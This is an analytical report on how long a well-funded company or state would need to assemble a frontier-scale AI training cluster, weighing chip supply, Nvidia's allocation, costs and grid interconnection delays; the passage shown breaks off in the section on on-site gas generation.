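# How long a rival would need to assemble a frontier-scale AI computing cluster

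## What would a rival have to assemble?

Developers train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers using a large body of data. This training run requires extensive knowledge, from how to design the model to how to choose the many small settings that keep a long run from failing. It also requires a facility with chips, a network to connect them, cooling, and, at the largest sizes, as much electricity as a city uses.

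A working method can spread quickly if an employee changes jobs, an intruder copies files, or a second laboratory develops it independently. Hardware might then be the main remaining delay for a rival, although a shortage of skilled staff or training data could also slow it down. In that case, how long a technical lead lasts depends largely on how fast a well-funded company or state can assemble a large cluster. This matters to the leading developer and to any government that hopes to act before others catch up.

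### From the chip to the site

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Operators pack these chips tightly into racks so that they can exchange data fast. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research institute Epoch AI, the standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then cool the water.

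A cluster needs a fast network as well as chips. Training spreads one model across all the chips, which must share intermediate results throughout the run, so the network between the racks must be fast enough for them to work as one machine. Epoch AI counts any group of AI buildings near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, as one data center if they have a common hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. The largest data center is therefore not always the largest training cluster. A developer can also link several campuses into one cluster, but this is still uncommon, and companies have shown it to work only below frontier scale. A rival that cannot find enough electricity in one place could try this, though the run would be more complicated and have more points of failure. In late 2025, Epoch's best guess was that training at a single site would remain the norm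 for two years, and the two targets used here assume a single site.

Electricity figures also need care, because sources measure power at different points. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, and facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default ratio of facility to IT power at peak of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Some company documents give a narrower figure than IT power, counting only the GPU servers. All of these figures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, but a rival has to secure the full amount.

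A frontier-scale cluster would be hard to build in secret. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, and a large site's cooling equipment is clearly visible in satellite images. Epoch bases many of its estimates on these images, and it believes its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

### The unit of account

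Chips differ too much for a plain count to be a useful measure, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that most developers used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of one H100, which is 1,979 trillion per second. For example, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reported about 110,000 chips of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation for the first stage of Colossus 2, its Memphis site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* converts them to 278,000 H100e, or roughly 2.5 per chip.

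H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. Two clusters with the same H100e rating can differ in memory, network speed and software quality, and therefore in how much of that peak a training run uses. A rival with weaker chips needs more of them to reach the same rating, so it has more chips to connect, cool and keep running.

### The two targets

The smaller target is a cluster of 100,000 H100e. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, reached that size in September 2024, when it was the largest in the world. Epoch estimates that a cluster of about this size trained Grok 4, the company's July 2025 model. It also estimates that the training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), its largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025.

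How long would the same run take a rival? An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training and half as fast as the 8-bit rate behind the H100e. Real runs fall well short of the peak, since chips wait for data and for one another; assume that they attain 40 percent of it. Then

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

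The run time depends on the assumed efficiency. The run takes 193 days at 30 percent and 116 days at 50 percent. If the rival could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the originally assumed efficiency, the time would halve to about 72 days.

A rival could also do the job with a smaller cluster. Half as many chips would take 290 days, so a rival who expected to wait more than 145 days for the second 50,000 H100e would finish sooner by starting without them.

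It is harder to say whether a run the size of Grok 4's would still produce a frontier model, because there appears to be no public compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. According to Epoch, the compute used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year. If that growth continues and runs stay the same length, frontier training that took 100,000 H100e in mid-2025 would take 500,000 in mid-2026 and 2.5 million in mid-2027. Epoch notes that developers could use fewer chips if they trained for longer.

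The larger target, one million H100e, lies on that line about 17 months after Grok 4, around the end of 2026. If efficiency held up at ten times the scale, a cluster of that size would do the Grok 4 run in about two weeks, or a run ten times as large in 145 days. The smaller cluster would need nearly four years for that larger run.

A second reason to treat 100,000 H100e as a floor is that a developer uses its chips for more than the final training run. It also tests ideas on smaller models, repeats failed runs, produces and grades training data, and serves the finished model to users. A rival with a complete and accurate recipe could skip much of the experimenting, but one with a partial recipe, or with staff who had never run a cluster of this size, could not, and would want much more computing power than the amount calculated above.

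### Where the frontier stands

Both targets come from the record that Epoch keeps of the largest single site. Selected entries run as follows.

| Date | Site and owner | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 |
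| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |

A line fitted to ten such points, up to May 2026, gives growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. This estimate is uncertain because there are only ten points and each has its own error. When Epoch randomly varied the data within those errors and refitted the line a thousand times, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or between a doubling every ten months and one every five. The database is weighted toward the United States and may have missed a large site elsewhere.

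Electrical capacity has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips use less power for the same computation. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for a cluster's power capacity had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, from 237 megawatts (MW) at Papillion to about 950 MW at Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power for each H100e in February 2025, while Colossus 2 had about 0.85 in June 2026. A rival that can get only older chips needs more of them, and more electricity, to reach the same computing capacity.

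Which site is largest depends on the measure, and lately the answer can change from week to week. Epoch's ranking of November 6, 2026 put New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, first by IT power at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Colossus 2 led by computing capacity with 1.11 million H100e, followed by Abilene with 1.02 million. A later edition of the database, which covers 99 sites instead of 96, raises Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which puts it first on both measures. The larger target is therefore roughly equal to the mid-2026 record and about two thirds of the latest one.

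In June, Epoch expected no site to meaningfully exceed Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, but expected several to reach at least two million H100e by early 2028. These projections can change. In October, Epoch cut its projection for one of those sites, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database. Even so, if a rival takes two years to reach a million H100e, the largest clusters will probably be bigger by then.

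### What the targets take in power and money

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the typical capital cost of a frontier site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion goes on IT hardware and $14 billion on electrical and cooling equipment, the building, labor and land. The total is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. The later estimate for Colossus 2 is close to the $44 billion figure, at $35.8 billion for at least 830 MW of server power, or about $43 billion per gigawatt.

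Existing sites give a fair idea of what each target would take. The ranges below proportionally scale Epoch's 2026 estimates for four of them (Colossus 1, Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle). The facility figures use Epoch's ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, and the chip and rack counts assume Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100e each.

| | Smaller target | Larger target |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 100,000 H100e | 1,000,000 H100e |
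| Blackwell chips | about 40,000 | about 400,000 |
| Racks of 72 chips | about 550 | about 5,500 |
| IT power | 80–125 MW | 0.8–1.3 GW |
| Facility power | 100–170 MW | 1.0–1.7 GW |
| Capital cost | $3–5 billion | $31–48 billion |

Simple scaling gives a rough estimate, particularly for the smaller target, because its builder would not get the prices that a buyer of 400,000 chips can negotiate.

Many large companies and most industrial states could reach the smaller target. Fewer could reach the larger one, which is about a twentieth of all the computing capacity that chipmakers had sold worldwide through 2025. Epoch estimates that total at 20.2 million H100e. On Epoch's figures, a steady one-gigawatt load would be about 3 percent of electricity generation in Britain, less than 0.2 percent in the United States, and half the US share in China.

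Campbell Hutcheson concludes in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Anthropic had customers and revenue by then, which a newcomer might lack. The finding therefore applies best to the kind of rival considered here, one backed by a rich parent company or a treasury.

### Lead time and critical path

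Such a rival's main constraint is time. A component's lead time runs from the decision to acquire it until it is ready for use. For a chip, that includes the wait in the supplier's queue, manufacture and delivery. The length of the project depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. It is not the sum of all the lead times, because a builder can order chips, apply for electricity and pour foundations at the same time.

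In a hypothetical project, the chips arrive after nine months, the building is ready after twelve and the power after twenty-four. Installing and testing the racks then takes two months, so the cluster starts work after twenty-six. Getting the chips six months sooner would not change that date, because the builder would still be waiting for power, but gas turbines that supplied power after twelve months would bring it forward by a year. An export control that delayed the chips by six months would not delay the cluster either, while one that delayed them by two years would delay it by nine months.

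## How long does it take to get the accelerators?

The hypothetical project above allowed nine months for the chips, which is generous judged by output alone. By Epoch's cost breakdown, the IT hardware of a site like Colossus 2 costs about $24 billion (30/44 of $35.8 billion). Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $89 billion for the three months to July 26, 2026, in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The hardware would have taken about 27 percent of that quarter's sales, or 25 days' worth. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion the next quarter, and at that rate the hardware would take three weeks' worth of sales.

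The cost estimate is consistent with a rough check. Nvidia estimates its revenue at about $25 billion per gigawatt for Grace Blackwell-generation systems. At that rate, it would have received about $21 billion for the 830 MW of server power at Colossus 2, and equipment from other suppliers could account for the rest of the estimated cost.

A rival would still have to wait more than a month for the racks after ordering them, because other customers have already claimed nearly everything Nvidia can make and Nvidia's suppliers need a long time to expand.

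### From wafer to working rack

An accelerator's processor starts as a silicon wafer, usually at the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC. TSMC has almost 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. The memory maker etches vertical channels through the memory dies, fills them with copper to carry signals and power, and bonds eight or twelve thinned dies into a stack. TSMC then joins the processor and several stacks in a step called advanced packaging, using its CoWoS process. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has eight stacks. The processor and memory can be made at the same time, but packaging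 can't start until both are ready.

Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the finished accelerators on boards and build the racks. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that more than 350 factories in 30 countries were working on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Manufacturers seldom publish how long each step takes. A working assumption is five to six months from a blank wafer to a finished rack, most of it at TSMC and the memory makers. The supply chain can apparently move quickly when Nvidia gives an order priority. After the US government agreed to let China buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, Nvidia restarted production and made roughly 250,000 of them between early January and early March 2026, according to IFP. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so this was roughly 250,000 H100e, or two and a half times the smaller target. Nvidia may have begun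 with part-finished wafers and memory in stock, in which case the full manufacturing time was longer.

Bringing the delivered racks into service adds a month or two. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Nvidia's largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. A newcomer without their experience would probably take longer.

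The Rubin launch has so far kept to its schedule. In May Nvidia planned to begin production shipments in the fall, and it began them in August. Rubin sales reached nearly $20 billion in the first quarter of shipments, just under 19 percent of data-center revenue, compared with a forecast of about 20 percent. The next generation could still be delayed. Nvidia warned in its filing for the July quarter that the complexity of its data-center systems had delayed production before and could do so again.

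### Which input is scarcest?

Nvidia can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows, so extra packaging capacity doesn't help if memory is short. When IFP surveyed the inputs in March 2026, all of them were in short supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer wafers, which Vera Rubin and several competing chips use, was three times capacity. Some customers were reportedly offering double the normal price. The three memory makers had sold their whole output for 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's projected CoWoS packaging output for the year.

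Since then, memory has probably become the tightest of these. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. TrendForce, a market research firm, then reported that the shortage would last through 2028. Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75 percent of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). SK Hynix and Micron are building new HBM plants, but IFP expected neither company's plants to reach mass production before 2027.

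Packaging looks easier to expand, since firms other than TSMC can do some of it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* puts Nvidia's agreements with one of them, Amkor, at nearly $3 billion, with billions more going into capacity at another, SPIL. But leading-edge wafers may be almost as scarce as memory. Prices are an imperfect guide to scarcity, because a dominant supplier with long-standing customers may ration its output instead of raising prices as far as it could.

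IFP's analysis helps test the idea that a rival waits for accelerators because other buyers have already claimed the output, not because the output doesn't exist. IFP examined whether making H200s for China would reduce the supply to American customers and concluded that it almost certainly would, because the chips share inputs and suppliers had no spare capacity. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight, so making 100,000 extra H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. The same calculation applies to any new buyer. A cluster of 400,000 B200s needs 3.2 million stacks, and in a year when suppliers are sold out, those stacks have to come from other customers' orders.

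This supports the conclusion, with two qualifications. Earlier orders cause a long wait only because suppliers cannot raise production to meet a new one, so the queue and the physical shortage are parts of the same problem. IFP's figures are also a maximum, because they assume that memory supply is fixed and rely on suppliers' statements from October 2025 to early 2026. Nvidia's data-center revenue has since grown 43 percent in six months, from $75.2 billion in the quarter ending in April to $107.6 billion in the quarter ending in October. Higher system prices explain some of this growth, but probably not all of it.

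Supply therefore seems nearly fixed over a few months but much less so over a year. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027, from 70 percent to 75 percent, citing stronger demand and extra manufacturing capacity that it expected to secure. The additional five percentage points are worth about $21 billion, nearly enough to buy the hardware for another Colossus 2. A newcomer could in principle get its chips from such growth without displacing other buyers, provided Nvidia did not give the extra output to existing customers.

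### How Nvidia divides its output

Allocation is the supplier's decision on which customers get scarce chips, how many and when. Nvidia's largest customers settle much of the allocation years ahead. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is deploying another two million Nvidia GPUs between mid-2026 and mid-2028. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, to be deployed through 2030. Every major cloud company had ordered Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform by the month shipments began.

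Nvidia makes similar commitments to its own suppliers. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts. The part that falls in fiscal 2028 grew from $87 billion to $203 billion between July and October. These commitments secure suppliers' output for Nvidia's customers and leave less for a rival that hopes to order accelerators of its own design instead of buying Nvidia's.

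Published backlog figures indicate demand but not how long a buyer would wait. Nvidia cited $500 billion in orders for 2025 and 2026, and by March 2026 it expected sales of at least $1 trillion through 2027. These totals cover several years and include systems already delivered, so dividing them by current output does not give the length of the queue. In *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, says his requests for more chips sometimes fail because the company has already sold them.

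A rich newcomer could afford to pay more for accelerators, but Nvidia is unlikely to sell it chips meant for regular customers. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reported that server makers had told large customers to expect increases of more than 15 percent in many cases on systems shipped from early 2027. On $24 billion of hardware, 15 percent is $3.6 billion, which a state or a very large company could afford. However, Nvidia seems to put its commitments to existing customers ahead of its margins. It has been absorbing higher component costs to honor existing orders at the agreed prices, even though it expects this to cut its gross margin from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent.

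Paying early would give a rival little leverage with Nvidia either. Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities in July, and it gives some investment-grade customers extra time to pay for large orders. Prepaying suppliers may help more. Kress indicated in November that Nvidia might do this to speed up their expansion. A rival could finance memory or packaging capacity in return for a share of the output, but it would then have to wait for the new capacity to start operating.

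A finished site with electricity is probably the best thing a newcomer can offer Nvidia. Nvidia warned in its filing that customers may postpone purchases because they have nowhere to install the systems. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. A buyer that can take delivery at once is valuable to Nvidia whenever another customer's building is late. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*, an automatically generated report of an investor event in December, describes Nvidia as selective about new projects by neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs. According to the report, Nvidia reviews the projects' location, timing, financing and planned customers.

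States have an extra advantage here because they can give land and power to a national cloud company. Nvidia's business with such government-backed projects more than tripled in the year to July. Most of that business goes through regional neoclouds.

Newcomers do get chips. Customers other than the biggest cloud companies accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October quarter, or 44 percent, although some of that capacity ends up with the big cloud companies. A rival AI developer might have more trouble getting chips because Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in the frontier laboratories the rival would be challenging. But Nvidia also has reason to want more customers, so it is hard to say whether it would help or hinder a rival.

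### How long a newcomer would wait

Nvidia's forecasts suggest, as a rough estimate, that a buyer joining the queue in December 2026 would get its chips after about sixteen months if Nvidia served everyone strictly in order. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion if the final quarter matches the company's forecast, and growth of 75 percent would raise it to $741 billion in fiscal 2028. In August, however, customers' own forecasts implied that revenue would double to about $847 billion. The difference is $106 billion of demand unmet at the end of January 2028, or a little under two months' output at the fiscal 2028 rate. The buyer would therefore wait for fourteen months of planned output and about two more months while Nvidia filled the remaining earlier orders.

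Some of those forecasts may never become firm orders, which would shorten the queue, but AWS and OpenAI already have claims on output after January 2028. Kress did not update the estimate of unconstrained demand in December, but she said demand was still significantly above supply.

Nvidia does not serve customers strictly in order, so it also helps to ask what share of its output a newcomer would need. The table below divides the hardware cost by different shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October quarter. It assumes the hardware costs $24 billion for the larger target and $2.4 billion for the smaller one.

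| Share of Nvidia's data-center output | Smaller target (100,000 H100e) | Larger target (1,000,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 months | 68 months |
| 2 percent | 3 months | 34 months |
| 5 percent | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 15 percent | 2 weeks | 5 months |

These delivery periods start when the first rack arrives. Growth in output would shorten the longer ones considerably. If output rose by 75 percent a year throughout, a buyer receiving 1 percent of it would need about 31 months to reach the larger target, and a buyer receiving 5 percent would need 10 to 11 months.

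The bottom row describes the largest customers. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, though a direct customer can be a server maker buying on behalf of others. The AWS order of two million GPUs over two years averages 250,000 a quarter, so at that rate the larger target's 400,000 Blackwell chips would take about five months to deliver. A company in this position could equip a new cluster quickly by redirecting chips it already has on order, which would leave fewer for its other projects.

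Five percent of Nvidia's output looks like a reasonable upper limit on what a newcomer could get, and 1 or 2 percent is more plausible for an ordinary company with plenty of money. In August, Nvidia expected the neoclouds' total capacity to grow from about 3 to 8 gigawatts during 2026. A newcomer that wanted a gigawatt within a year would be asking for a fifth as much as that whole group was expected to add. This is a lot for one buyer with no history, but a state-backed project with a powered site and a multi-year contract might manage it.

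On these assumptions, a well-funded newcomer would get the chips for the smaller target in 3 to 12 months. The low end requires Nvidia to redirect systems already in production, and the high end allows time to fill a new order starting from blank wafers. The larger target would take about 12 to 20 months and require an unusually large allocation. Both ranges are judgments, and they would lengthen if demand grew faster than Nvidia's suppliers could expand.

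### Would other accelerators come sooner?

Most alternatives to Nvidia's chips depend on the same suppliers. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI355X all use HBM and TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers and CoWoS packaging. A buyer who switches to another designer therefore still faces the shortage, and may be relying on a company with less purchasing power than Nvidia. In late 2025, TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the packaging capacity it had asked for.

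Google and Amazon also need their chips themselves. Google executives said demand for TPUs exceeded supply by so much that even eight-year-old ones were fully in use. AWS expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026, and Goldman reported in April that some of Amazon's chips were largely sold out years in advance.

AMD, which sells to anyone, is the more realistic second supplier. Its queue could be shorter if fewer customers have booked its share of TSMC's output, but that share is small. Epoch estimates that AMD had sold only about 79,200 of its MI325X chips by late 2025. An order for the smaller target would be large for AMD. For the larger target, AMD would probably have to compete with Nvidia for new capacity from TSMC and the memory makers.

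A rival has a better chance of getting older Nvidia chips. Most large customers moved on to Blackwell in 2025, and combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. This left Nvidia with about 700,000 H200s in stock. It made another 250,000 in early 2026, and IFP estimated that the stock had reached up to 950,000 by March, assuming none had been sold. Sales to China did not use up the stock, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 inventory and purchase obligations in the first half of fiscal 2027. It is uncertain how many remain.

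A buyer not subject to export controls could reach the smaller target by finding 100,000 of these chips, without waiting for TSMC or the memory makers. At the reported prices of $27,000 to $34,000 each, they would cost $2.7–3.4 billion. If the servers were also available, delivery might take two or three months. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100e that Colossus 1 needed in early 2025, however, the cluster would draw 140 MW of IT power, compared with about 85 MW for one as efficient as Colossus 2. Even the entire March stock would have fallen just short of the larger target, and running it would have taken 1.3 gigawatts.

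A rival that wants 100,000 used H100s or H200s at once would probably have to rent them or buy a company that owns them, because their owners have little reason to sell. Nvidia had sold an estimated 4.3 million of the two models by the end of 2025, and the smaller target would take little more than 2 percent of them. But the typical on-demand rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, although rents normally fall as a chip ages. Kress said in February that cloud companies had sold out even their Hopper chips, the generation that includes both models.

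## How long does it take to get the electricity?

A buyer with chips on order also needs power for them, 1.0 to 1.7 gigawatts (GW) for the larger target and a tenth of that for the smaller. Most developers apply for grid power through large-load interconnection, in which a grid operator studies and connects a very large consumer. This takes three years or more in the busiest parts of the United States. A company that brings its own gas turbines can have several hundred megawatts running within five months, although it may then have to defend them in court.

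### The steps of a grid connection

The developer first sends the local utility a request stating the site, the load and the date it wants power. It pays for the studies, posts a deposit or other security, and often has to prove that it controls the land.

Engineers then model the grid with the new load added. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, including after the sudden loss of another line or a power plant, and whether voltage would stay within limits. They also check what would happen if the data center suddenly disconnected from the grid. The studies produce a list of upgrades, with costs and dates.

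If the developer accepts the list, it signs an agreement with the utility that sets who pays and how much power the site may draw at each stage. The utility builds a substation, which lowers the transmission grid's high voltage to a level the site can use, and adds or strengthens lines where the studies found a weak point. It then tests the protective equipment and switches on the connection, often in stages, so a campus can start its first building before it has its full supply.

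Some of these steps can overlap. For example, a developer can order transformers before it has an agreement if it accepts the risk of not needing them. A new high-voltage line is harder to speed up because it needs a route, permits and the consent of landowners. Procedures also differ between utilities. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) proposes making them more consistent, partly by borrowing from reforms to the separate queue for power plants.

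That separate queue is for projects that supply the grid, such as solar farms and gas plants, but its wait times are often mistaken for those of data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation, as Osmonbekov reported in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 4.8 years for projects finished in the first half of 2026. Both figures include the time developers spent on financing and construction, and exclude projects that were abandoned. These waits affect a data center only indirectly, when a region is so short of generation that a new customer has to wait for one of these plants.

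### Waiting times in Texas and the mid-Atlantic

ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, won approval in June 2026 to study large connection requests in groups. It puts qualified projects of 75 MW or more into a single study, divides the available capacity among them and identifies the new lines they need. Even the smaller target exceeds 75 MW. According to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), ERCOT planned to classify the first group, called Batch Zero, in August 2026 and publish a transmission plan for it in fall 2027. Most of the projects were expected to be operating by 2030.

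To take part in Batch Zero, most developers had to post $50,000 of security per megawatt by July 24, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero*. For the larger target, the deposit would be $50–85 million, or less than 0.2 percent of the cluster's capital cost. A rich rival could easily afford that, but if it missed the deadline it would have to wait for the next group, which ERCOT expects to open to applications in summer 2027. If that group takes as long as the original schedule for Batch Zero, about 15 months from deposit to plan, a newcomer that decided to build in December 2026 would have its plan in late 2028. If the substation and lines then took another one to two years, it would get power three to four years after its decision.

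Governor Greg Abbott disrupted that schedule on August 3, when he ordered that data centers seeking a connection be audited before ERCOT approved any more. ERCOT stopped classifying and studying Batch Zero projects and refused to energize data centers until it had verified them, which it expected to take several months, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The state's utility regulator later let ERCOT continue processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The pause did not cover approved projects already under construction, sites that generate all their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

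BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). ERCOT set a December 10 target for its audit reports, so the direct delay may be only four or five months. The delay could be longer because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own pause after she takes office on January 19.

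PJM, the grid operator for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, has no single waiting time for data centers, because the local utility handles each request while PJM plans the regional lines. In December 2023, PJM selected one such line, the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, and asked for it by June 2027. The high-voltage line is intended partly to serve growing data-center demand. Its planned schedule was three and a half years, not counting delays from any dispute over the route.

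Northern Virginia, inside PJM's territory, has the world's densest concentration of data centers. Dominion Energy, its main utility, told developers in 2024 that a new site of more than 100 MW might wait up to seven years for power. That figure is a maximum and now two years old, so a newcomer might wait less near a strong power line with spare capacity. It would still be unlikely to get a gigawatt within two years, which is what companies typically ask for, Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov. Burke also predicted that 50 to 60 percent of data-center projects would run late.

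### Why the queue is longer than the demand

The size of a queue is a poor guide to how long a new customer will wait. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) put ERCOT's large-load requests at about 226 GW in late 2025. By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW, and the governor's August letter cited about 474 GW, according to Pillsbury. Requests had more than doubled in nine months, to over five times the Texas grid's record demand.

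Developers could not build nearly that much. Data centers made up nearly 89 percent of the June total, or about 390 GW. At the power per H100e assumed for the two targets, all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide through 2025 would draw only 20 to 34 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility regulator, expects that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026).

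Requesting a grid connection costs little compared with building a data center, so a developer that doesn't know which utility will answer first has good reason to file several requests. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, therefore requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, prove they control a site, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

ERCOT's screening removes much of the excess. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that ERCOT expected Batch Zero to include 362 projects totaling about 192 GW and leave out 373 totaling more than 300 GW. At $50,000 per megawatt, the included projects could have posted up to $9.6 billion in total, which suggests that many of their developers are serious, but 192 GW is still about twice the record peak demand.

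A low completion rate can mislead in the other direction when most requests are new. Using ERCOT's slides, the unofficial tracker lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* counts 9.0 GW approved to energize and 3.9 GW operating in March 2026, less than 1 percent of the queue. Most of the requests were under a year old, so few could have reached operation whatever their merits. Speculative requests also slow down the real ones, because engineers have to study both and each withdrawal changes the study results for the remaining projects.

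### Transformers and turbines

Even an approved project has to wait for equipment. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that US lead times in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect a power plant to the transmission grid, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate a faulty circuit, is also delaying projects. In July 2026 CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, found that lead times for some equipment, once under a year, had reached three or four years.

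A buyer who pays more can get a transformer sooner, but another buyer may then wait longer. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, who led a November study of the shortage, says that utilities have to outbid data-center developers who can pay a premium for speed. His team found that transformer supply could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, 2026).

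Large gas turbines take even longer. Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in March 2026 that they needed more than five years from order to delivery, compared with 18 to 36 months for smaller ones. Mitsubishi Power was signing contracts in mid-2026 for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). GE Vernova had orders and reserved production slots for 122 GW by the third quarter, as Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* reports.

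Waits for gas turbines may be near their peak. Wood Mackenzie expects them to start falling by 2027 as new factories open, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. That would be little help to a buyer who needs power in 2027 or 2028.

### Generating power on site

On-site gas generation avoids the grid study and the transmission lines. Builders use many small machines instead of a few large ones to keep the wait short. Stargate Frontier, a Texas campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI, has a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The larger target would need 240 to 410 engines of that size, about 4 MW each, plus spares to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

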